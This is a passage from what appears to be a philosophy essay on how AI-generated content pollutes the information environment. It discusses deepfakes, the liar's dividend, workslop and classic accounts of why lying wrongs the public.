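McShane thinks the argument against ecosystems having interests fails. Biologists now distinguish several meanings of "unit of selection". If it means whatever makes copies of itself, then only genes would have interests. If it means whatever interacts directly with its surroundings, then organisms, groups and perhaps ecosystems would have them. If it means whatever displays the adaptations that evolution produces, the candidates are genes and species. None of these meanings picks out all organisms and only organisms. Past selection is also a poor guide to what is good for something now, since behaviour that helped an animal's ancestors may kill it when the climate changes.

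These objections seem right, but they only rebut one argument against the view that ecosystems have interests. As McShane says, anyone who holds that view still has to show that these interests aren't just our own, projected onto the ecosystem. This is even harder to show for the information environment, because people made it for their own purposes.

### An artefact without clear boundaries

What is good for a car depends on what is good for people. Oil is good for the engine because someone wants to drive. But an artefact might have interests of its own if it were enough like a living thing. McShane describes a puzzle due to John Basl and Ronald Sandler about two organisms that are identical inside, except that one evolved and engineers built the other. It would be very odd if only the one that evolved had interests.

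Parts of the information environment maintain themselves to some degree. Some digital archives keep several copies of each file, compare them regularly and use the intact copies to repair damaged ones. But such an archive would restore a forged document just as it would a genuine one. If a librarian reduced the number of copies of each file from ten to two, we could ask whether two were enough for the people who rely on the archive, but it is hard to see what else could make ten better than two.

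The information environment's boundaries also depend on people, since it contains whatever they learn from. Tree rings became part of it when someone worked out how to date droughts from them. Vague boundaries don't by themselves rule out having interests. McShane points out that our bodies contain thousands of species of bacteria, which help regulate metabolism and immunity, and nobody concludes that people have no interests. But the information environment, unlike a person, has no point of view from which things go well or badly, and if nobody learned anything from it, nothing would distinguish it from the rest of the world.

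Organisations are better candidates. A newspaper or a university can adopt a plan, carry it out and regret the result, so perhaps it has interests that differ from those of its members. But the information environment includes rival newspapers, advertisers and the consumer groups that complain about them, and these parties have no way of deciding anything together.

It is also hard to say which changes would be bad for a shared environment. Attfield reports an argument by James Sterba that ecosystems face this problem too. Ecologists have largely given up the idea of a balance of nature and consider disequilibrium as normal as equilibrium, so no particular state seems to be the good one for an ecosystem. Callicott says that Leopold himself rejected the balance metaphor. That defends Leopold's ecology, but we still need a way to tell damage from ordinary change.

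The only plausible way to judge whether a change harms the information environment seems to be to look at how it affects people. When European scholars stopped writing in Latin, many of their neighbours could read their work for the first time, while scholars abroad found it harder to read. Whether this was an improvement depends on who could learn what, and how much it mattered to them. Similarly, as machines write more of the web, we can't tell whether a fall in the share of human writing is damage until we know what readers and writers lose by it.

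### The last reader

Something could still have value in itself without having interests. The best-known argument that nature has such value is Routley's case of the last man. After the world system collapses, the only survivor sets about painlessly destroying every animal and plant he can reach. He seems to comply with a common liberal principle, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Routley thought the last man was nevertheless behaving badly, and that we therefore need a new ethic.

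Suppose instead that the survivor leaves the plants and animals alone and alters written records, with access to every library and archive. He reverses the findings of scientific papers, changes the names in parish registers and adds insults to love letters. Nobody is ever misled, because he is the last person who will ever read anything.

Many people will feel that the last reader does something wrong by destroying the archives, even though this harms no living person. One explanation is that the archives have intrinsic value. As with the hailstorm that broke the windscreens, we can remove the wrongdoing and suppose that the last reader leaves the archives alone and the discs slowly decay after his death. Many people would probably find that a pity too, though it is hard to picture a silent library without imagining oneself in it.

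Attfield describes another thought experiment, by Donald Scherer, that gives a reason for caution. Scherer compared imaginary planets. Lifeless has value only to those who might use it, while Flora, whose organisms repair and reproduce themselves, also has value of its own. A dead planet with an archive on it seems closer to Lifeless than to Flora. Someone who thinks a great poem is valuable even if nobody will ever read it would disagree, but that view of the poem doesn't obviously extend to the whole archive.

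Another explanation is that the last reader wrongs the authors. People who write letters or report experiments often care what will happen to their work after they die. People disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead, since the dead no longer exist to be worse off. But most of us think a promise to a dying friend still binds us after the friend dies, which suggests that a person's interests can extend to events after their death.

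Two variations on the case support this explanation. Scrambling temperature readings from automatic weather stations seems less bad than tampering with letters, even if it destroys as much information. Rewriting someone's diary seems worse than burning it. Neither act deceives anybody, but rewriting the diary attributes words to the writer that they never wrote. If the dead authors are the victims, then the last reader does wrong persons, and a person-centred account can explain why. It could also explain what is wrong with publishing a machine-written poem under a dead poet's name.

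A third explanation is that the last reader shows bad character. John Passmore and Thomas Hill said this about Routley's last man, and Hill thought that people who destroy nature lack humility and gratitude. Attfield reports that critics ask what makes vandalism bad in the first place, and Floridi could ask the same about the boy in the dumping ground. Vandalizing the archives is bad because it is a poor way to treat the people whose work taught the last reader nearly everything he knows.

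Perhaps the archives also have intrinsic value, but that wouldn't by itself make them moral patients. Routley himself denied that trees have rights. He said it can be wrong to mutilate a tree or a piece of property even if it has no right not to be mutilated. If a sonnet is valuable in itself, we all have a reason not to destroy the last copy. But if someone does destroy it, we can't make it up to the sonnet, because nothing would count as making the sonnet better off. A baby can't tell us what it wants, but we can still ask what would be good for it.

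McShane mentions a view of this kind as one way forward for environmental ethics. On this view, certain states of ecosystems could be good without being good *for* the ecosystems. Applied to archives, the view implies that corrupting them is bad but doesn't harm them, since harm requires an interest. The last reader could then cause a loss that falls on no person, but the loss wouldn't be a strongly distinct harm. McShane says that such a view has to explain why something is good if it benefits nobody, and how to weigh it against things that do benefit someone. Intuitions about the last reader help little with either question, because nobody else's welfare is at stake.

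Routley has another example that is closer to AI pollution. The last man is an industrialist whose automated factories make cars from renewable and recyclable materials, sell them to a dummy buyer and scrap them soon afterwards to raise output. In the web version, the last reader's computers write millions of false pages, and other programs visit them to raise the traffic figures. This is case A with one person left alive. It seems pointless, and perhaps a little sad, but much less wrong than rewriting the love letters, because it destroys nothing that anyone made. The intuition about the last reader therefore supports protecting existing records more strongly than it supports keeping worthless new pages off the web.

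### A guardian for a river

A thing can have legal rights whether or not it is a moral patient. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. He called the idea "neither fanciful nor devoid of operational content" (quoted in Pain and Pepper, *Can Personhood Protect the Environment?*).

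Stone was thinking of cases like a polluted stream. Under the existing rules, a landowner downstream could sue the polluter, but the court would consider only the landowner's losses, and any damages would go to the landowner. If the landowner preferred to take money and put up with the pollution, the stream stayed dirty. Stone wanted a guardian to be able to sue in the stream's name. The court would then count the damage to the stream itself, and the money would go towards repairing it. He pointed out that companies already had legal rights and lawyers to speak for them. He answered the objection that nobody knows what a natural object needs by saying that it is clear enough when a lawn needs water.

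The lawyer Davis Keeler, in a reply also called *Should Trees Have Standing?*, objected that the interests Stone wanted to protect belonged to individuals, such as those who enjoyed a forest, and not to nature. Keeler may be right, but Stone's procedure could still be useful, because a guardian could sue over the whole loss when a thousand people each lose too little from pollution to go to court. Stone later wrote that he was moved by the question "What sort of planet will this be?" (quoted in *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene*, 2023) and not by a concern with moral and legal philosophy for its own sake.

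New Zealand has since done something similar. Its *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* recognises the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole" called Te Awa Tupua, and makes it a legal person. Two people act on its behalf, one nominated by the Māori tribes, or iwi, with interests in the river and the other by the government. They must promote the river's health and well-being, but existing private property rights in the river are generally unchanged.

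The Act leaves open whether people can wrong a river. It defines "health and well-being" to include social, cultural and economic well-being, so the guardians' duties cover the communities along the river as well as the water. One of the Act's purposes is to settle historical claims by the Whanganui iwi against the Crown. Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* compares this legal status to a company's and explains that it is meant to let iwi protect their ancestors. Someone who regards the river as an ancestor may well believe that we owe duties to the river itself. But the legal arrangement doesn't require this belief, just as people can sue a company without thinking that it has feelings.

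A guardian may also have less power than the title suggests. Reynecke argues that legal personality allowed the government to avoid Māori claims to power and sovereignty, and calls the framework for the river "instrumentally hollow".

A legislature could appoint a guardian for a public archive or for some other part of the information environment. Existing law for shared information can also protect either without making it a legal person. David Bollier, who writes about shared resources, describes new legal mechanisms that protect people's access to and use of many kinds of commons, including digital ones. A guardian for an archive would probably end up protecting people's access and use too. The Whanganui guardians can ask ecologists whether the river's fish are dying. A guardian for an archive could check whether its records were accurate and easy to find, but would have to ask readers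 and writers, including those no false page had ever misled, which failures mattered.

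## How people who are never misled can still be harmed

If the information environment has no interests of its own, polluting it can harm only people. On that view, pollution is a distinct harm only if it hurts people it doesn't mislead as well as those it does. Synthetic content could do this by making true evidence less convincing, by making honest speakers easier to dismiss, or by leaving recipients to do the checking that senders skipped.

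### Two accounts of harm

According to the comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had it not happened. On Joel Feinberg's 1984 account, an event harms someone if and only if it sets back one of their interests. People have an interest in whatever they have a stake in, such as their health, their savings or a book they are trying to finish.

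The two accounts usually agree, but they can disagree when a loss in one respect brings a gain in another. Suppose an employer receives so many machine-written applications that it deletes a batch unread, including one that would have got the applicant the job. A month later the firm collapses and never pays its staff. The applicant is better off than if the employer had read the application, so the deletion did no harm on the comparative account. It did do harm on Feinberg's account, because the applicant had a stake in getting a fair hearing.

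The difference matters here because the same person can gain from some synthetic content and lose from the rest. Someone who relies on a chatbot to translate letters from the tax office may be better off with AI systems than without them, even if fakes have made news videos useless to them. On the comparative account, the fakes harmed this person, but AI systems as a whole did not. On Feinberg's account, we can say that one of the person's interests has suffered without first adding up all the gains and losses. The safest examples of harm are those that both accounts count as harm.

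### True warnings that nobody heeds

Suppose a town receives 100 reports of local dangers in a year, and 95 are genuine. The residents know these numbers but can't tell a genuine report from a false one, and they act only on reports they are at least 90% confident in. At first their confidence is 95%, so they act on all 100 and are wrong five times. Then someone adds 90 fakes that look just like the other reports. Now 95 out of 190 reports are genuine, so confidence falls to 50% and the residents act on none of them. The fakes deceive nobody, but they lead the residents to ignore all 95 genuine reports.

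The fakes have made the town worse off, even though the five false reports a year that used to fool the residents no longer do. Counting only deceptions would show an improvement. The residents' 90% threshold makes sense if acting on a false report loses nine times as much as acting on a true one gains, because a nine-in-ten chance of gaining one unit exactly balances a one-in-ten chance of losing nine. On this scale, the town used to gain 95 units a year from true reports and lose 45 from false ones, for a net gain of 50. Now it gains and loses nothing, so it is 50 units a year worse off.

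Six fakes would have been enough to change what the residents do. After five, 95 of 105 reports are genuine, so confidence is still slightly above 90%, and the sixth takes it slightly below. The other 84 have no further effect on what the residents do, but they make confidence harder to restore.

Residents with a lower threshold would be harmed too. If the danger is a flood and the precaution is an hour's walk uphill, it is sensible to act on a 50% chance. The residents then walk uphill 190 times a year, and 95 of those walks are unnecessary, compared with five before. They don't believe the false reports, but they think each one is likely enough to be true to justify the walk.

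The philosopher Don Fallis made the general argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Deepfakes are realistic recordings, made with machine learning, that typically show people saying or doing things they never said or did. Fallis drew on Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, in which a signal carries information about an event by changing how probable the event is. Suppose the residents would put the chance of a particular danger at 10% without a report. A report used to raise that to 95% but now raises it only to 50%. The report still carries information, but less than before, and Fallis argued that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry in the same way. *Seeing is not believing*, an essay Fallis wrote for a general audience, explains why this matters. People don't have the time or energy to verify everything, so they need some sources they can simply trust, and video is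 often the best substitute for being there.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga, in *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves* (2022), compare photographs and videos to animal signals, and reply that the threat may be negligible even if deepfakes produce more false positives. The comparison is useful because an alarm call can be worth heeding even if many such calls are false. It also highlights an assumption in the example of the town, that the residents have only the reports themselves to go on. If the 95 genuine reports came from a weather service whose messages the residents could recognise, fakes from elsewhere need not lower anyone's confidence in them. The fakes would then mainly reduce confidence in reports from people without a reputation, such as a farmer who films the rising river on a phone.

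### Alternatives that readers cannot rule out

Blake-Turner (2020) argues in *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment* that even one false story may take knowledge away from people who don't believe it. The argument uses a theory on which a person knows something if and only if they can rule out all the relevant alternatives to it. If only the butler, the valet and the gardener could have committed a murder, evidence that clears the valet and the gardener is enough for us to know that the butler did it. But if someone points out that the butler may have a twin, the same evidence is no longer enough, because on this theory drawing attention to an alternative makes it relevant.

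Blake-Turner's main example is about American football. In 2016 the quarterback Colin Kaepernick knelt during the national anthem to protest against police violence, and most people on both sides agreed that no quarterback had protested politically in this way before. Then in 2018 a post spread on social media claiming that another quarterback, Tim Tebow, had knelt in 2012 to protest against abortion. Readers who did not believe the post might still have been unable to rule it out, just as we can't rule out that the number of stars is even, though we have no good reason to believe it. Even readers who could rule out the Tebow story might have started to wonder whether some other player had knelt first.

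The argument requires only that a story present an alternative, not that anyone intend to deceive, so it applies equally to a language model's accidental errors.

One could object that if knowledge were this fragile, a stranger at a bus station could destroy our knowledge that Barack Obama was born in the United States by telling us he was born in Argentina. Blake-Turner answers that most people have plenty of evidence against the stranger's claim, while someone who had almost none would, and should, lose the knowledge. This answer works for facts that reporters have investigated thoroughly, but the evidence about a village election or a local factory's safety record may be so thin that one invented story is enough to destroy what people know.

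But losing knowledge is not always a harm. Readers who still believe that Kaepernick was first will answer a quiz question about it correctly whether or not their belief counts as knowledge. Harris's *Real Fakes* (2022) distinguishes three effects of fakes: they can make people believe falsehoods, stop people believing truths, or undermine the support for true beliefs that people keep. Harris suggests that the first two matter most in practice, because what people do depends on what they believe. The town's residents suffer the second effect. Blake-Turner's readers may suffer only the third, and it is hard to see how that harms them unless they want knowledge for its own sake or later have to defend their beliefs.

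Blake-Turner also argues that false stories degrade the epistemic environment, by which he means all the resources and circumstances that affect how easily a community's members can know things, including experts and microscopes as well as news. False stories do this by giving people more alternatives to rule out, weakening their confidence in sources, and making them more suspicious in general, though he knew of only anecdotal evidence for the loss of confidence. This loss need not be people's own fault, because an environment can be worse even if everyone responds to it rationally. If you had overwhelming evidence that a demon was deceiving you, you would be right to suspend judgment about nearly everything, but you would still be in a terrible position to learn anything. Similarly, readers who are right to doubt genuine videos may still have lost something.

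### Recordings as a check on what people say

Recordings also affect how carefully people speak. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings support our trust in what other people say in two ways. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. More often, Rini thinks, recordings discourage false statements, because even a dishonest person who knows that someone may have filmed an event has a reason to describe it accurately. This applies mainly to public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record them at home.

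Rini's main worry is therefore that people will start to distrust all recordings after a few public disputes about whether a recording is real, not that they will believe deepfakes. Philosophers have argued that seeing something in a photograph is closer to seeing it directly than to hearing about it from someone. Rini once saw a nineteenth-century painting of a ruined temple in Sicily and felt that something was wrong with it. The painter had moved the temple to improve the composition, as a photograph confirmed. If anyone can fabricate a recording, recordings become more like paintings. We can trust them only as far as we trust whoever made them, so they can no longer serve as an independent check on what people say.

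If that happened, even people who never watch a deepfake would be worse off, because the speakers they rely on would have less reason to be careful. Rini describes these consequences as speculative, and they depend on people no longer trusting recordings at all.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, doubts that this will happen. Habgood-Coote argues that relying on a photograph has always been more like relying on a thermometer than like seeing for oneself. A thermometer is trustworthy because people designed, calibrated and maintained it properly, and we trust news photographs because newsrooms treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Some people have always broken such rules, so deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote adds that recordings may never have supported everything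 else, since we can also check people's statements against one another.

History supports much of this reply. In 1869, after a photographer had sold pictures of supposed ghosts, a writer in the New York *World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later, Eugène Appert used actors and pasted-on heads to fabricate photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune. Some footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 actually showed toy boats. Photographs remained credible, partly because journalists began to treat "faker" as an insult and made not faking part of their professional identity. Recordings have thus been useful for most of their history despite a good deal of fakery.

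But recordings can do harm by becoming less reliable, even if they don't become worthless. In the town, reports at 50% are still informative, yet the residents ignore them all. Habgood-Coote's argument therefore supports a limit on how bad things are likely to get, but it doesn't show that nobody is harmed. The historical recovery also depended on photographers with careers and reputations to protect, and an anonymous account posting synthetic videos has neither. In 2023 Habgood-Coote also pointed out that most deepfakes were unconvincing and that good ones took skill, many images of the target and considerable computing power, but that is much less true now.

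### Crying fake

In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some of his opponents said the video was a deepfake and he was dead. Rini reports that the video was probably genuine, but that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Here the damage came from people's knowledge that deepfakes were possible.

Politicians can exploit the same knowledge to escape the consequences of their actions. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In the best-known test of it, *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said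 something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants read about the scandal and others watched a video of it.

Participants then saw the politician's supposed response, which the researchers had written. In one version, the politician said nothing. In another, the politician called the story false and stressed how hard it is now to know what is real. In a third, the politician also called the story false, but blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. Afterwards, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the change in support compared with silence, in standard deviations. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

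| False claim by the politician | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is real | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, politicians gained support by falsely calling written stories fake. About 44% of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician called the story fake. The false claims won over even some supporters of the other party, and they worked better than apologising. But Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

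False denials mostly failed against genuine video, but blaming opponents worked in 2022 after failing in 2021. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the change. Deepfakes had become more familiar, and the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%. The later experiment also used a different pool of participants and took place just after an election, when people may have been readier to defend their own side. Video generators have improved greatly since then, so these results may overstate how much protection a genuine video gives today.

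In three of the experiments, the politicians' claims had no clear effect on whether people believed the story, but participants in the fifth answered a more direct question about whether the politician had made the remark. About 44% thought so when the politician stayed silent, compared with 36% and 35% after the two false claims. Most of that drop came from people becoming unsure. The share who answered in the middle of the scale rose from 31% to about 36% and 38%, while the share who rejected the story rose by only two or three points. So the false claims seem to have made people unsure of something true more often than they convinced them of something false, much as the fakes did in the town.

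The role of synthetic content in this is less clear. False claims of misinformation worked best against written stories, which people could invent long before AI, and were only "at least as effective" as a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The experiments also varied what the politician said but not how many fakes were in circulation, so they show that liars can gain from such claims, but not that more fakes would make the claims more effective. That is plausible, since a claim that something is fake should be easier to believe when fakes are common.

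People who tell the truth may be wronged when others don't believe them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where listeners give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice against the speaker's identity. When residents of Flint, Michigan complained that their tap water smelled of sewage, officials repeatedly dismissed them, and researchers later found dangerous levels of lead. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) use this example in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* and argue that generative AI gives people new ways to commit the same injustice, such as dismissing real evidence as a deepfake. A candidate for Congress in Missouri claimed that the video of a police officer killing George Floyd was a deepfake, in an attempt to discredit the Black Lives Matter movement.

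The witnesses had something true to tell, and the candidate wronged them as knowers by treating them as if they did not. Kay and colleagues point out that this also harms others, because a society that ignores some of its members loses what they could have told it. People who expect not to be believed may eventually stop speaking up, and then nobody knows what they would have said.

Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice doesn't cover everyone whom fakes make less credible. If half of all videos are fake and listeners doubt every stranger's video equally, an honest stranger is harmed by losing credibility, but not because of prejudice. Listeners do commit testimonial injustice if they use the existence of fakes as an excuse to doubt people they were already inclined to doubt. Even a uniform loss of credibility would affect people unequally, because those whose word counts for least need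 recordings most. In 2018 a senior official in Japan's finance ministry denied sexually harassing a reporter, and he had to resign only because she had recorded him on her phone. A minister with a press office would need such evidence much less than she did.

### Who does the checking

People in the town can often avoid these losses by checking each report before deciding whether to act. But they then have to check 190 reports, rather than 100, to find the same 95 genuine ones. Their loss is now the burden of extra verification, which closely resembles what Silbey and Hartzog call asymmetrical imposition.

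Science used to have some protection from this because writing a plausible paper took expertise and months of work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* argues that this effort acted as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of it without making papers easier to check to the same degree. A reviewer still has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, work out any unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Every reader who wants to verify the argument has to repeat this work, even though the author only had to organise it once.

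The same paper gives some signs of strain. A study of one major AI conference found that AI had generated 21% of the peer reviews. arXiv is a site where researchers post papers before journals publish them. In October 2025 its computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review first, because AI had made it so easy to produce surveys that contain no new research. The rule protects readers, but it also delays researchers who write careful surveys without AI, much like the honest authors who could not submit stories to *Clarkesworld*.

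Better AI could also make checking easier, but the paper argues that this won't be enough by itself, because people who profit from publishing worthless papers can keep using cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. Acquier and Cossey (2025), in *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution*, add that AI makes fabricated scholarship easier to produce and harder to detect. They discuss a pseudo-scientific article that named the chatbot Grok 3 as a co-author.

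There is also some evidence from offices, where "workslop" means AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance to move a task forward. *AI Workslop* (De Fine Licht, 2026) reports a representative survey of full-time American desk workers by Liebscher and colleagues. About 53% admitted that they had at some point sent AI-generated work that they themselves rated as careless, poor or unhelpful. About 38% said they had received some in the past month, from an average of 2.2 colleagues, or roughly one in five of the people they worked with regularly. These recipients estimated that dealing with it took them 3.3 hours a month, mostly for reading, evaluating and reworking.

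Averaged over all desk workers, this comes to about an hour and a quarter a month. The loss is real but modest, and it falls unevenly, because most workers reported receiving no such work. The figures also rest on people's own judgments, and it is hard to tell whether AI or a tired colleague wrote a vague memo. De Fine Licht stresses that readers can't tell from a polished but hollow document how hard its sender worked. The sender may have tried hard on a task they didn't understand. Baltes and colleagues found a similar pattern in discussions among software developers, where reviewers complained that code had become easy to generate but still took a lot of effort to review.

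Few of these recipients are deceived for long. A reviewer who discovers that a citation is invented, for example, is left with no false belief about it. When recipients are more careful, the content misleads fewer of them, but they lose more time.

### The flood in the next valley

In case C, fakes are so common that a reader doubts a genuine video of a flood until it is too late to leave. On both accounts of harm, the fakes harmed this reader. Without them, the reader would have believed the video and left in time, and so would have been better off. The fakes also set back the reader's interest in staying safe. Since the reader never believed anything false, the harm is at least weakly distinct.

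Missing out on a true belief harms people who needed the information, or who at least wanted it for its own sake. The reader in case C needed it and lost the chance to escape. But a viewer who wrongly suspects that a stranger's birthday video is fake loses nothing significant, so not everyone who doubts a genuine video is harmed.

The other objection to the verdict, that the reader's loss is just part of the harm of deceiving other people, fails because the 90 fakes in the town deceive nobody. Perhaps the residents would never have become suspicious if earlier fakes hadn't fooled someone. But people can also learn about fakes from an honest demonstration, such as the video in which BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump.

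The harm in case C is most likely when people have little time and no second source. People who doubt a video can usually phone a neighbour or look for an official warning, and in the experiments of 2021 and 2022, politicians who called genuine videos fake mostly failed to discredit them.

### Costs and wrongs

A critic might accept that all these people lose something but deny that anyone has wronged them. Such losses are a common part of living among other people. Honest travellers queue at airport security because a few people have attacked planes, but we blame the attackers for the attacks and hardly think of the queue as a second wrong. Perhaps having to doubt genuine videos and check colleagues' memos is likewise a loss but not a separate wrong.

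It can be wrong to burden people even without misleading them. Suppose someone phones an airport with a bomb threat that nobody believes. The staff still have to search the terminal, and thousands of passengers wait for hours. The caller has deceived no one but has clearly wronged the passengers by wasting their time for no good reason. We may overlook the wait only because an attack would be so much worse.

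De Fine Licht argues that producing workslop is wrong when it imposes substantial burdens that the sender could reasonably have prevented and that would not have arisen anyway. The reason against imposing a burden is stronger when the burden is more severe or easier to avoid. The reason not to harm people is also normally stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit. If a worker saves half an hour by sending unchecked AI output and a colleague then spends an hour correcting it, the time saved doesn't excuse the time lost. Consent can change the verdict, as when a team agrees to share rough machine-written drafts. Passing on poor work can also be permissible if the harm is minor or if an impossible deadline leaves no better option.

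These conditions were meant for workplaces, but they seem to apply to the wider information environment too, and in one respect the case is stronger there. Colleagues can agree to accept rough drafts and can send bad ones back, but people outside an organisation typically can't do either, as de Fine Licht says of clients, patients and members of the public. Checking is also often less work overall when the sender does it. If a writer could check a report in half an hour, and a dozen readers would each need twenty minutes, leaving it to the readers saves the writer half an hour but takes the readers a total of four hours.

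Some harms to people who were never misled are not wrongs. A researcher might discover, and truthfully announce, that half of all flood videos are fake. A reader who hears this may ignore a genuine video and be hurt in the flood. On the comparative account, the announcement harmed the reader, who would otherwise have left in time. But the researcher wronged nobody by telling the truth about a danger that other people had created. A satirist who clearly labels a synthetic video does not wrong flood victims either, since viewers who can recognise it as synthetic have no reason to trust other videos less. Someone who posts the same video without a label has much less of an excuse, because they could have avoided the harm by adding a few words.

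Doing wrong is also different from deserving blame, since people may shift burdens onto others without quite noticing. De Fine Licht cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which participants had a machine report die rolls for them. Participants were much more willing to let it cheat when they could give it a vague goal than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. Someone who asks a chatbot to "draft the report" is similarly distant from the details, though they usually don't intend to cheat. For reasons like these, de Fine Licht usually prefers improving working conditions to punishing people. Blake-Turner, by contrast, thinks we should reproach even people who spread false stories through no fault of their own, because otherwise we seem to condone what they do and bad habits will not change.

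Many small burdens are permissible under the test. If an unchecked email takes up half a minute of each reader's time, each reader has only a weak complaint against the sender, even if they receive hundreds like it every week from different people.

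## Trust in what people say as a good held in common

A reader who loses half a minute to an email has little to complain about. But if millions of such messages make people less willing to trust what others say, the public as a whole may have a complaint that no individual has. Philosophers made a similar claim about lying long before it could be automated.

### Wronging people who never hear the lie

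In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Immanuel Kant considered a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether the intended victim is inside. The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied that when we can't avoid answering, we owe the truth to everyone. In Kant's view, someone who lies to the murderer doesn't wrong him, but does as much as one person can to make people stop believing statements in general. Contracts, and the rights that depend on them, would then lose their force. Kant called this "a wrong which is done to mankind".

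Few people accept that we may not lie to the murderer, but we can still ask how such a lie would wrong mankind. Kant says that the liar does wrong "formally, though not materially", by acting on a principle that would destroy trust if everyone accepted it. He can't have thought that a single lie would stop people from believing contracts. A lie can therefore wrong humanity without harming anyone, which makes it a distinct wrong but doesn't show that there is a distinct harm.

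John Stuart Mill claimed in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), that every departure from the truth slightly weakens "the trustworthiness of human assertion", which he called the main support of social well-being. On this view, each lie does everyone a small harm. Mill allowed exceptions, such as hiding information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when denial is the only way to hide the fact and hiding it spares someone a great and undeserved evil. He wanted these exceptions clearly limited so that they would weaken trust as little as possible.

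Mill's word "trustworthiness" covers both how much people believe one another and how reliable what they believe is, and one can change without the other. If nobody discovers a lie, people go on believing one another as much as before, but what they believe is slightly less reliable. People may also become more suspicious, even of honest speakers, when everyone hears about a lie that fooled nobody.

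In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok says, in a line that Time quoted, that trust needs as much protection as air and water. In a later passage, reproduced in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2010), she adds that damage to trust, like damage to the atmosphere, accumulates and is hard to reverse. But she also says that people need some distrust, just as they need air that isn't pure oxygen.

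Bok's moral argument is about fairness. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, explains it by describing a world in which truth-telling is not the common practice. People there would have to find out everything for themselves, and couldn't even get the education they needed to do so. Everyone benefits from not living in that world, including liars, because a lie works only where most people tell the truth. But liars leave others to keep up the practice. A passenger who dodges the fare on a half-empty train treats the paying passengers unfairly in the same way, even if nobody at the railway notices the missing money.

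Seana Shiffrin's account, first set out in *Speech Matters* (2014), is closer to Kant's. In *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, Shiffrin (2019) argues that people need to be able to believe what others say about their own minds, especially during a conflict, which they could otherwise settle only by force. If people generally accepted the liar's motive as a reason for speaking, it would be irrational to trust speakers. Shiffrin also says that lies in circulation compromise everyone's ability to trust others rationally and wholeheartedly, even when the lies are kept secret.

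In a review of *Speech Matters*, Simpson objects that this is too all-or-nothing. If people can rebuild relations with someone who has attacked them, as Shiffrin believes, they can surely do so with someone who has lied to them. Most of us already live on good terms with people who sometimes lie. When other critics pointed out that trust seems resilient, Shiffrin replied that it is looking less so, but that the argument doesn't depend on whether lies actually stop people from trusting. Evidence of resilience therefore doesn't refute the argument, but the argument also can't establish whether trust has been damaged. Anyone who wants to show a harm needs something like Mill's claim, and evidence for it.

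### Speakers who do not mean to deceive

These accounts require different things of the speaker. Bok counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive someone with it. Kant requires an intentionally false declaration. For Shiffrin, the speaker must present something as true without believing it, but need not hope to deceive anyone, so a witness who repeats an alibi that no juror could believe still lies. For Mill, even an unintentional departure from the truth weakens trust.

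It is disputed whether a language model believes anything, and so whether it could be lying when it states the wrong dose of a medicine. On Mill's account this doesn't matter, because the error makes assertions less reliable either way. But the account also covers a grandfather who misremembers the year of a flood. He may do a tiny harm, though it would be odd to say he has wronged the public.

The grandfather and someone who publishes ten thousand unchecked pages differ in how much care each could have been expected to take. Shiffrin mentions a duty to take due care not to pass on inaccurate information. A publisher can breach this duty without lying, even if the AI system has no intentions.

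Sometimes a person deploying an AI system does know that something is false. Salomé Viljoen, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a dispute at McClatchy, which owns the *Miami Herald* and *The Sacramento Bee*. In April 2026, the company introduced an AI tool that turns its journalists' reporting into new articles. Executives wanted to put reporters' names on these articles, and one said that human bylines showed "authority" to Google and so would raise the articles in search results. Journalists at several of the company's papers refused to allow their names to be used, arguing that the practice undermined trust between local newsrooms and their communities.

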